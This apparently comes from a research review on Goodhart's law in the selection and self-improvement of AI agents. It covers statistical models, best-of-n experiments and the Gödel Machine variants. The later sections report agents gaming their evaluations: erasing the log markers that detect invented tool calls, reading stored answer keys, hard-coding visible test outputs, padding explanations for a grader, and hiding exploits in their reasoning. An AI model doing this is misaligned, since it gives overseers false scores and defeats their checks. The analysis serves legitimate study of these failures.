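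El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved several results of this kind for a score equal to the goal plus an error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, obtained more general ones. Both groups assume in most of their results that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and work out two specific cases. The main results are as follows:

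| Source | Goal | Error | Independent? | Average goal among survivors as the cut-off rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | uniform from 0 to 1 | exponential | yes | rises, then levels off |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | uniform from 0 to 1 | power law with finite variance | yes | rises, then falls back to the unselected average |
| Kwa and colleagues | finite average, no upper limit | tail thinner than any exponential | yes | grows without limit |
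| Kwa and colleagues | finite average, much thinner tail than the error | subexponential | yes | returns to the unselected average |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi | normal, with more variance than the error | normal | no | grows without limit |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi | exponential | power law, with large errors tied to low goal values | no | falls to its minimum |

An error is subexponential if a very large sum of two independent errors almost always comes from one huge error. This condition is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed.

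Whether a heavy-tailed error does harm depends on how its tail compares with the goal's. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the score becomes an excellent guide to the goal among the top candidates. If the error has the heavier tail, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among those candidates. As a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors, they suggest that even when the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.99 in the whole population, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive. In some of their cases, however, selection does harm only when it is much stricter.

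Whether the error is independent of the goal matters as much as how heavy its tails are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet selecting for high scores makes the goal worse without limit. The worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors, so they get the highest scores. In the second case of Majka and El-Mhamdi, candidates that do poorly on the goal also tend to have the largest errors.

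Even light-tailed errors can make high scores misleading if the errors depend on true ability. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which scores are noisy for candidates within one standard deviation of average ability and exact for everyone else. At high cut-offs, nearly all the candidates who pass come from the noisy middle group, so selection cannot find exceptional ones.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's reassuring result for normal distributions assumes that the goal varies more than the error. The example with 100 candidates doesn't meet this condition, because ability has a variance of 4 and noise a variance of 9. This does no harm if the noise is independent of ability. But if weaker agents tended strongly to have luckier scores, with a correlation of −5/6 between ability and noise, expected ability would fall by a third of a point for each extra point of score.

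Whether real errors have heavy tails is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are programs trained to score text as people would. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. Kwa and colleagues also think that the assumption of independence probably fails in practice. The theorems about unbounded errors do not apply directly to a benchmark that reports the share of tasks solved, because no score can exceed 100%.

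### Bounded scores and rare exploits

Even if the score has a maximum, a different kind of agent can still reach the top. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways the extremal variant of Goodhart's law arises. Designers may have inferred a rule from ordinary cases that is too simple for extreme ones, or the process that produces the measurements may change beyond some point. For example, a wind gauge may start to read too low above the speeds it was designed for.

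A mixed population can produce such a change. Suppose that one candidate in 200 has an exploit, a trick that earns a full score on every task without solving any, and that the other 199 are ordinary agents that score far below the maximum. The exploit hardly affects the average score, and a check of a few randomly chosen agents would probably miss it. But a candidate with the exploit always gets the highest score, and the chance that at least one of N candidates has it is 1 − 0.995^N.

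The table combines this with the earlier example, where the standard deviation is 2 for ability and 3 for noise. It assumes that carriers have average ability.

| Candidates | Chance that an exploit is present | Winner's true lead without exploits | Winner's expected true lead with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 18% | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 39% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 3.6 | 0.02 |

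A larger population helps up to about 40 candidates. Beyond that, the growing risk of picking an agent that carries an exploit outweighs the benefit of having more ordinary agents to choose from. At 1,000 candidates, selection brings almost no real gain, even though the score keeps rising. The risk depends on how many candidates the developers score over the whole run, so a population of 50 that they replace completely 20 times carries about the same risk as a single round with 1,000, if exploits arise at the same rate.

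Longer tests reduce noise but do not remove this kind of exploit, because a trick that works on 16 tasks also works on 1,600 tasks of the same type. A perfect score among agents that usually solve 40% would make most developers suspicious, but an exploit that added ten percentage points would attract less attention and could still often produce the highest score.

The rate of one in 200 is only an illustration. No one knows the actual rate before a run, and it can rise during the run as winning agents that use the exploit pass it on.

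### Best-of-n experiments

Researchers have studied the effect of population size most closely in best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. This is one round of selection without inheritance, so researchers can vary n while keeping everything else the same.

The classic experiments are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and treated its scores as the true goal. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. Finally, they selected the answers that a proxy scored highest and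 scored them with the gold model.

They expressed the strength of selection as a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual output. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows very slowly. It is about 2.4 for 1,000 answers and 3.2 for 60,000. The gold score, measured from a starting value of zero, followed the curve

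R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α is the rate at which selection initially improves the true score, and β determines how quickly the benefit fades. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and further sampling lowers it. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also predicted results for up to 60,000.

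They linked the two coefficients to variants of Goodhart's law. Independent normal noise makes the true score rise more slowly than the proxy score but can never make it fall, so they attributed the gap between the initial slopes to the regressional variant. They attributed the later decline, and so most of β, to the extremal variant, in which selection finds answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped.

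This reading is plausible, but a good curve fit doesn't prove it. The gold model was a stand-in for human judgement, and Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Kwa and colleagues suspect a related cause, which is that the errors depend on true quality. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, and light-tailed errors that were independent of true quality would not cause a decline.

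*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four possibilities: the true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that, as n grew, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell under ordinary best-of-n but kept improving under a more pessimistic selection rule.

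Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain which shape to expect when every answer is either right or wrong. The system succeeds if the best-scoring right answer beats the best-scoring wrong one. With few samples, the averages matter most, so sampling helps if right answers usually score higher. With many samples, the upper tails decide. If scores are normal and wrong answers have a lower average but a wider spread, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

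n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² ÷ 2(σ_w − σ_c)²)

where μ and σ are the averages and standard deviations of the scores, for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If the averages differ by 3 points and the standard deviations are 2 for right answers and 3 for wrong ones, n* is about 90. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 2.5 instead, n* is about 66 million. A modest difference in spread can therefore decide whether anyone ever sees the decline.

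Yano and colleagues tested the idea with six reward models on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pair. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. As the number of samples n grew, accuracy kept rising in some settings but fell in others, where stopping early by a rule based on the formula gave better results than using all the samples.

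## Traits that rise along with the score

Unlike luck, a shortcut passes from an agent to its descendants. The shortcut might be a habit that suits the test's format or a wrong goal that coincides with the right one on the test tasks. An agent that uses one and its copies all keep their high scores when developers re-test them on more tasks of the same kind. Selection increases every heritable trait that tends to be stronger in high-scoring agents, whether or not the trait makes them more competent.

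This is how the causal variant of Goodhart's law works in a population. Raising the measure need not raise the goal. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. Informative answers are both longer and better, so longer answers may tend to be better. A reward model can then learn to favour length, and selecting on its scores yields longer answers that are no better.

In a fixed pool of answers, choosing long ones would tend to find informative ones. This correlation weakens once a population can produce new variants, because a mutation can lengthen an answer by adding either information or padding, and padding is easier to produce.

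### The Price equation

Evolutionary biologists have a formula for how much a trait changes from one generation to the next. It is named after George Price, who worked on it around 1970:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Applied to agents, the terms mean the following:

- z is the amount of some trait in an agent, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next.
- w is the number of descendants an agent leaves, and w̄ is the average of w.
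- Cov(w, z) is the covariance between the two. It is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants. This is the contribution of selection.
- E(w Δz) covers everything else, such as mutation and faulty copying. Here Δz is the average trait among an agent's descendants minus the agent's own, and E is an average over all agents. Parents with many descendants count for more.

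Suppose one agent has a trait (z = 1) and leaves three descendants, while another lacks it (z = 0) and leaves one. The covariance is 0.5 and w̄ is 2, so selection raises the average of z by 0.25, from 0.50 to 0.75. If one of the first agent's three descendants loses the trait, the last term is −0.5, which cancels the covariance. Two of the four descendants then have the trait, the same share as in the parents' generation.

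Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, responds to critics who dismiss the equation as a tautology and compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that the secret of success is to score one goal more than your opponent. Frank agrees that the equation is an identity, true of any two populations with known lines of descent, but argues that it is useful because it separates selection from everything else. The equation alone cannot predict several generations ahead, which requires further assumptions about how variation and mutation develop.

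### Skill and shortcuts in one score

Suppose an agent's score is the sum of its skill and its shortcuts, both measured in test points. The two are independent across the population, with a variance of 4 for skill and 8 for shortcuts, and descendants inherit both exactly. An agent with an average score leaves one descendant, and each extra point adds 0.05 descendants on average.

The covariance of each part with the number of descendants is 0.05 times its variance. Skill therefore rises by 0.2 points in one round and shortcuts by 0.4, so two thirds of the 0.6-point gain in score comes from shortcuts. Stronger selection would make both parts rise faster, but in the same proportion.

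Because the variance of 8 comes from a heritable trait, the next generation starts with all 0.6 points, and they show up again in a re-test on similar tasks. If the variance came from luck, the next generation would keep only the 0.2 points that came from skill.

The split also depends on whether skilled agents have more shortcuts or fewer. Skill rises by 0.05 × (4 + c) per round, where c is the covariance between skill and shortcuts. It rises by 0.3 if c is 2 and does not change if c is −4. If c is −5, skill falls by 0.05 per round while the score rises by 0.1. The covariance could plausibly be negative if skill and shortcuts compete for space, for instance when test-specific advice crowds general advice out of an agent's instructions.

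Useful traits can spread in the same way. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine in which agents can also edit the procedure that modifies them. The system selected agents for task performance, but some began to track their own performance and store knowledge for later generations without being instructed to. This evidence comes from reading the agents' code, so it does not show how much these traits contributed to the scores.

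### When mutation supplies shortcuts more readily

Selection can only spread variants that already exist. Once the best of the original variants have spread, further gains in score depend on new mutations. Suppose one new variant in 20 gains a point through a shortcut and one in 200 through skill. Selection favours both equally, so about ten of every eleven further points come from shortcuts.

Mutation can also damage what agents already have, since most random changes to a working program make it worse. A general skill may depend on more parts of the program than a shortcut does. The next table adds this damage to the earlier example, with an average loss per round of 0.3 points of skill and 0.1 points of shortcuts, assuming the variances stay the same.

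| | Skill | Shortcuts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, per round | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Mutation, per round | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Total, per round | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Total after 20 rounds | −2 | +6 | +4 |

The score rises steadily while skill declines. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes the point at which selection improves a trait as much as transmission degrades it, so the trait stops changing. Here, skill loses more in transmission than it gains from selection, while shortcuts have a net gain.

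However, if a test has only a few weaknesses, a population of agents may soon exploit them all, after which any further gain in score has to come from skill.

Nobody has measured these rates separately for coding agents, but damaging edits seem to be common. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) scored every new agent in several runs on the same ten tasks. In the median run with the Hyperagents system, the average success rate was 17%, and only 5% of new agents solved the four tasks needed to go on to a full evaluation. The two figures rose to 29.5% and 45% when the edits were guided by a model that had learned to predict the effects of changes. The ten tasks come from the benchmark itself, so some of the improvement could come from shortcuts.

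Developers can also try to make edits more general. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has an agent compare its attempts at several tasks before it edits itself, or compare its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another lineage. The aim is to find recurring weaknesses rather than accidents of a single task. This raised a small Qwen model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%, and Liu and colleagues also report gains on benchmarks not used in the search.

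Their theoretical model cannot show drift, though. It treats an agent as a list of L features, each right or wrong, and a task as a random set of k features that must all be right. An agent with d wrong features solves ((L − d) ÷ L)^k of the tasks. If 5 of 20 features are wrong and each task needs 3, the agent solves 42%. Correcting any feature brings the agent closer to the ideal program, so the model contains no shortcuts.

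### Research groups selected on publication count

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, simulated drift among scientists who never cheat. Their model has 100 research groups, each with two main characteristics. Power, W, is the chance that the group detects a true effect. Effort, e, runs from 1 to 100 and stands for rigour. More effort means fewer studies but also fewer false positives:

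- chance of starting a study in a given time step = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e
- false positive rate = W ÷ (1 + (1 − W)e)

In the simulation, one new hypothesis in ten is true. For new hypotheses, journals publish every positive result and no negative ones. At the end of each time step, the simulation draws ten groups at random and closes the oldest. It then draws another ten at random, and the one with the most accumulated credit founds a new group, which inherits its methods with occasional small random changes. No group alters its methods in response to incentives.

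For groups with a power of 0.8, the formulas give these results:

| | Effort 75 (the starting value) | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a study, per time step | 0.625 | 1 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 67% |
| Publications per time step | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Share of publications that are false | 36% | 88% |

A group that puts in minimal effort publishes almost nine times as much. It also makes more true discoveries because it runs more studies, but it publishes 7.5 false findings for each true one.

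When Smaldino and McElreath fixed power at 0.8 and let effort evolve, effort fell and false findings increased. When they fixed effort and let power evolve, power and the false positive rate both rose to 1, so every study had a positive result.

They then let groups repeat published studies. If a replication failed, the group that published the original study lost 100 times the credit earned by a new finding. The share of studies that were replications rose from 1% to about 8%, but effort still fell. When they forced half of all studies to be replications, effort declined more slowly but still fell to its minimum.

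A simpler version of the model, without evolution, helps explain why. It compared groups with false positive rates of 5% and 20%. With enough replication, the careful groups earned more on average, but the highest earners were careless groups that escaped detection by luck. The full model picks the most successful of ten groups to reproduce, so the top of the distribution matters more than the average.

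Smaldino and McElreath also collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect small effects was only 0.24 and did not rise over time, despite repeated calls for improvement. This fits the idea that incentives keep poor methods in use, but it shows stagnation rather than the collapse in the simulation. Smaldino and McElreath call the empirical evidence persuasive but not conclusive, and note that publication volume rarely decides a scientist's career on its own.

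The same logic applies to agents because it needs only variation, inheritance and a score that affects reproduction, but the size of the effect may differ. The simulation ran for a million time steps, enough to replace the whole population 10,000 times, while the Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds. But a language model can change an agent far more in one edit than a new research group differs from its parent.

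The scores also differ, because journals in the model accept any positive result, while a coding benchmark tests each answer, so careless work often fails. The closest parallel to those journals is a benchmark whose tests accept many wrong answers. Developers can also re-test every leading agent, which takes far fewer resources than replicating every published study several times.

### Low scorers on the way to a solution

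Selection can fail even when the score has no errors and no shortcuts, because a score that identifies finished solutions perfectly may still be a poor guide to which unfinished ones are worth developing. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such an objective deceptive. They illustrate this with the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people pull their fingers apart. To escape, people first have to push their fingers together, which looks like a step in the wrong direction.

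Lehman and Stanley tested this with a simulated robot in mazes. A small neural network steered the robot, and an evolutionary algorithm gradually changed and enlarged the network. They compared three ways of choosing which networks reproduced: by how close to the exit the robot finished, by how far it finished from where others had finished, and at random. The mazes had dead ends near the exit, so a robot could score high for closeness while stuck in one.

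| Maze | Closeness to exit | Novelty of end point | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not reported |

In the hard maze, selecting robots for closeness to the exit worked no better than selecting them at random. A successful route first led away from the exit, so selection kept discarding the robots that took it.

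Lehman and Stanley's experiment shows that an exact score can still mislead selection, but novelty is not a general remedy, because agents can game it too. The mazes were designed to be deceptive, and the robot's end point was a good measure of novelty for this task. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could always find somewhere new to go outside the maze, and selecting for novelty stopped helping.

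*How novelty search escapes the deceptive trap of learning to learn* describes a similar trap in the evolution of agents that can learn. At first, a fixed rule that suits the test raises the score more easily than a rudimentary ability to learn, so selection tends to favour the rule. The population then loses the ability to learn, which is the more promising trait if the goal is competence at unseen tasks.

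### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

Self-modifying coding agents raise the same problem, because an agent's score may not predict how good its descendants will be. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that better coders are also better at improving themselves. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found only a weak link between the two abilities.

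They call an agent together with all its descendants a clade, a term they take from the biologist Julian Huxley. An agent's clade metaproductivity is the expected performance of the best agent that its clade will contain when the search ends. Nobody can know this in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by the pooled success rate of the clade so far:

estimate = tasks solved by the clade ÷ tasks attempted by the clade

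Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 21 and 24. Agent B solves 24, and its children solve 33 and 36. A scores higher than B, 50% against 40%, but B has the higher clade estimate, which pools an agent's results with its children's. B's estimate is 93 ÷ 180, or 52%, and A's is 75 ÷ 180, or 42%.

The machine usually extends agents with high estimates, but it draws at random from a range around each estimate, so agents from clades with few results are sometimes extended too. It selects agents for further testing separately, favouring those with high scores of their own. The best members of a clade therefore get more weight in the pooled rate, which moves the estimate away from the clade's average score and towards that of its best agent.

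To measure the mismatch, Wang and colleagues recorded the highest success rate among each agent's descendants in finished searches. They then checked how well each system's selection measure correlated with that rate. The comparison included SICA, a self-improving coding agent that always extends the best agent so far. The table gives the correlations, first with each agent weighted by the number of test results behind its estimate and then unweighted.

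| Selection measure | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| SICA: agent's own score | 0.44 / 0.44 | 0.27 / 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine: agent's own score | 0.29 / 0.41 | 0.38 / 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine: clade's pooled score | 0.78 / 0.51 | 0.63 / 0.87 |

An agent's own score is clearly an imperfect guide to how well its descendants will perform. The advantage of the clade measure is harder to judge, because it uses results from descendants while the rival measures use only the agent's own. Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own results and the whole branch containing its best descendant, so the measure did not include the result it was meant to predict, but it still used close relatives of that branch. A new agent has no descendants, so its estimate starts out as its own score. An agent and its parent also often have the same best descendant, so the data points are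 not independent.

Wang and colleagues also compared the best agents that each system found within 800 task evaluations:

| | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | stopped by repeated errors | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

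On SWE-bench, the lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is two tasks out of 60, and the searches had already used these same tasks for selection. The time saved is much larger, but part of it comes from running many edits and tests in parallel.

A longer search on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified raised the success rate from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the rate rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, so much of the improvement carried over. Using the same language model, a leading human-designed agent solved 39.6% of these unseen tasks, one task fewer. Wang and colleagues did not test an agent found with a rival selection rule on those tasks, so the result does not show that selecting by clade produces more general skill.

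### Whether descendants' scores are a better measure

A descendant's score comes from the same benchmark as its ancestor's, so it is just as much a proxy for general competence. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) therefore groups lineage statistics with other methods that use task results to decide which agents to extend.

Pooling does help with two other problems. It reduces the effect of luck because the estimate rests on more test results, and it helps with deception because an agent with a low score gets credit if its descendants do well.

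Pooling results across a lineage does not remove the effect of inherited shortcuts, and it can make them harder to eliminate. Suppose every agent in one lineage solves 40% of tasks through skill and another 15% through a shortcut, while every agent in a second lineage solves 50% through skill alone. More data from the same benchmark makes selection more likely to favor the first lineage, even though it is less skilled. The first lineage has the higher pooled score about 70% of the time with 60 results per lineage, and about 96% of the time with 600.

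Wang and colleagues prove that a machine with access to true clade metaproductivity could imitate a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The proof assumes that only the final agent's performance on the evaluation tasks matters. Under that assumption the measure and the goal are the same, so Goodhart's law cannot apply. The theorem does not rule out gaming when designers want competence beyond those tasks.

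The results of an agent's descendants measure its ability to produce better-scoring agents more directly than its coding skill does, but the benchmark still determines what counts as better.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) kept the clade rule for choosing parents but changed the score. It compared a search that used a fixed coding benchmark with one that added a code reviewer, which the system improved during the run. Both searches used the clade rule. The search with the fixed benchmark stopped finding better agents partway through, and its best agent passed 75.0% of held-out tasks, against 82.1% for the other search. This suggests that a better rule for choosing parents cannot make up for everything the score leaves out. The plateau does not prove that the search had come to favor shortcuts, since a fixed benchmark may simply run out of useful information.

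## Agents that act on the test itself

Some agents can change the program that scores them, read the answers it uses, or work out what it will reward. This is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. It differs from a habit that suits the test's format, such as padding an answer, which leaves the test unchanged. An agent that controls its own score can reach the maximum whatever its ability, so its score may have no connection to its competence.

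### What an exploit needs

An exploit of this kind requires access, ability and a selection rule that rewards it. Access means the agent can reach something the score depends on. A log that the scoring program reads or a folder of old results may be enough. Ability means the agent can turn this access into points, by accident or by reasoning. The selection rule rewards the exploit if the agent leaves more descendants by using it than it would through honest work.

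Suppose that a gaming agent gets full marks unless the developers catch it, which happens with probability d, and gets zero if they do. An honest agent solves a share h of the tasks. On average, gaming pays if

1 − d > h

If the probability of detection, d, is 0.3, gaming raises the expected score of any agent that can honestly solve less than 70% of the tasks. The gain is therefore largest for weak agents and on hard tasks. If a system copies only its top scorers, gaming can spread even where it does not raise the average score, because the agents that escape detection still get the highest scores.

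### The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers

In their side experiment on hallucination, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model behind its agents. When given a very long text, the model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result instead of running the command. In one log, its output included a claim that six tests had passed, although it had not run any.

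To detect this, the researchers had each agent's program write special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for showing no sign of invention. Only if it showed none could it earn up to one more point for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

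In a run of 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 without tampering with the check. Its ancestors had improved the logging, and later versions tried ways of handling invented calls, such as deleting them from the text. Another agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers from the log, against its instructions, so the check could not detect the fault, which remained.

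The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents while they modified themselves, but those functions relied on evidence from code that the agents could edit. Zhang and colleagues found that such hacking was more frequent when the functions were visible, though they do not say by how much.

It is unclear whether the agent meant to defeat the check. A comment in its new code describes a more structured log format and does not mention hallucination. The agent may have been tidying the log without seeing the consequence, or it may have had a reason it did not write down. In either case, the selection rule gives an agent a higher chance of becoming a parent for scoring 2.0.

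### Accidents and reasoned exploits

Some exploits clearly involve no understanding. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems in which one language model rewrites another's instructions and keeps the version that scores best. One system was meant to bring a model's 1-to-5 ratings of code closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The model then produced text that the surrounding program could not parse, so the program silently filled in a 3 for every rating. The 3s happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the model's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the broken instructions until a person noticed.

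In another of Wahi's systems, a language model graded an agent's explanations of its findings. The optimiser could not see or edit the grader, but it inferred that the grader tended to pass explanations containing certain terms, and it had the agent wrap every explanation in stock phrases full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

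The clearest example in Wahi's collection of an agent reasoning its way to an exploit involved stored answers. Some agents could browse files, and their workspaces contained results from earlier evaluations. When a task seemed ambiguous, an agent searched its workspace, found the expected answer and wrote in its reasoning that it would output exactly that text.

A small population limits the risk from blind variation but offers little protection against an agent that can reason. Such an agent may find an exploit on its first attempt and can look for another if the developers fix that one.

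An agent's written reasoning may reveal an exploit it reasoned its way to, but not reliably. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train four open models on coding tasks with a leaky evaluator, and all four learned to bypass it. The written reasoning hid or disguised the exploit about 30% of the time in two of the models and nearly always in the other two.

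### Perfect scores from stored answers

Wahi compared runs that had access to stored answers with clean runs on six sets of legal and commercial tasks. With access, the agents scored 100% on every set. The clean scores varied widely:

| Task set | Clean score | Cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope misclassification | 35.3% | 6 of 17 |
| Commercial contract analysis | 68.1% | 32 of 47 |
| Deliverables language | 70.6% | 12 of 17 |
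| Co-employment risk | 78.9% | 15 of 19 |
| Template completeness | 83.3% | 15 of 18 |
| Policy placement | 88.9% | 8 of 9 |

The exploit added 11 points where the agents already performed well and 65 where they performed poorly. A selection rule that used only the exploited scores could not distinguish these cases.

A mistake in the contract set exposed the exploit. The answer key for one case required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest reading of the contract leads to that answer, but the runs that used the exploit passed the case.

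For the clean runs, Wahi both deleted the stored results and took away the file tools. Some agents without the tools kept trying to open reference files and timed out, so part of the difference in scores may reflect the loss of useful tools. The sets are also small, each score comes from a single run, and all the agents came from one family of models. These limits cast little doubt on the exploit itself, because the logs record it. However, the experiment does not show that selection produced the exploit, since the agents read the answers during ordinary evaluation, before any system had favoured agents that did so.

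### SpecBench

Coding agents often don't need stray files, because developers give them tests to work with. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examines how far success on these visible tests overstates the quality of the program. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. Held-out tests then check whether the features work together. For a database, a visible test might check whether the program can join two tables, and a held-out test might check whether it can also group and filter the result. *SpecBench* measures the overstatement as a gap, the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

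Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse than stronger ones on the held-out tests. Large gaps between visible and held-out scores were more common on large programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size is only a rough predictor (R² = 0.21).

These four programs show what can lie behind a gap:

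| Program | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that memorised the visible tests | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Genuine C compiler from the same search | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Database with features that did not work together | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| C compiler built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |

The memorising compiler contained a 2,900-line table that matched each visible test to its expected output. The search had already produced a genuine compiler that passed 43% of the held-out tests. It selected the memorising compiler, which passed none of them, because that one had a higher visible score.

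Such deliberate exploits were rare. Faults like the database's, where each feature worked alone but could not pass information to the others, were far more typical. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but the agent may simply have been unable to design a large system. The fourth program supports that reading, because Anthropic's model Claude wrote it under human supervision and nobody had optimised it against SpecBench. It still had a gap, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject, a fault that the tests used to develop it had never checked for.

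Choosing the highest-scoring version does not explain most of the gap either. With Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 points under three search methods, including one that keeps refining a single program and returns the last version. Adding tests of combined features to the visible set cut the gap on a database task from 35 to 9 points but widened it on the C compiler by 25 points.

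An earlier version of the study examined agents that improve existing code. Three language models spent 100 steps on each task, trying to speed up 43 GPU kernels (small programs that run on graphics chips) and improve solutions to ten algorithmic problems. For the kernels, the visible score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. In 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of the algorithmic ones, the visible score improved but the hidden score did not. On the kernels, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real gain grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

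Goodhart's law predicts this widening gap under stronger optimisation, but some of the failures may not be gaming. If a kernel takes up 2% of training time, doubling its speed makes training only about 1% faster, and measurement noise could hide that gain. When the agents were asked to look for gaming in their own work after each visible improvement, the rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on the algorithmic problems.

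### Cheating that spreads between agents

In all these cases, an exploit could reach other agents only through copies or descendants. Agents that share their work can also learn exploits from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test or report that the test was wrong, or it could cheat by making the faulty test pass.

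Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated. In another, a note saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had accepted.

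Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. No agent cheated on the second problem, so the spread depends on the task.

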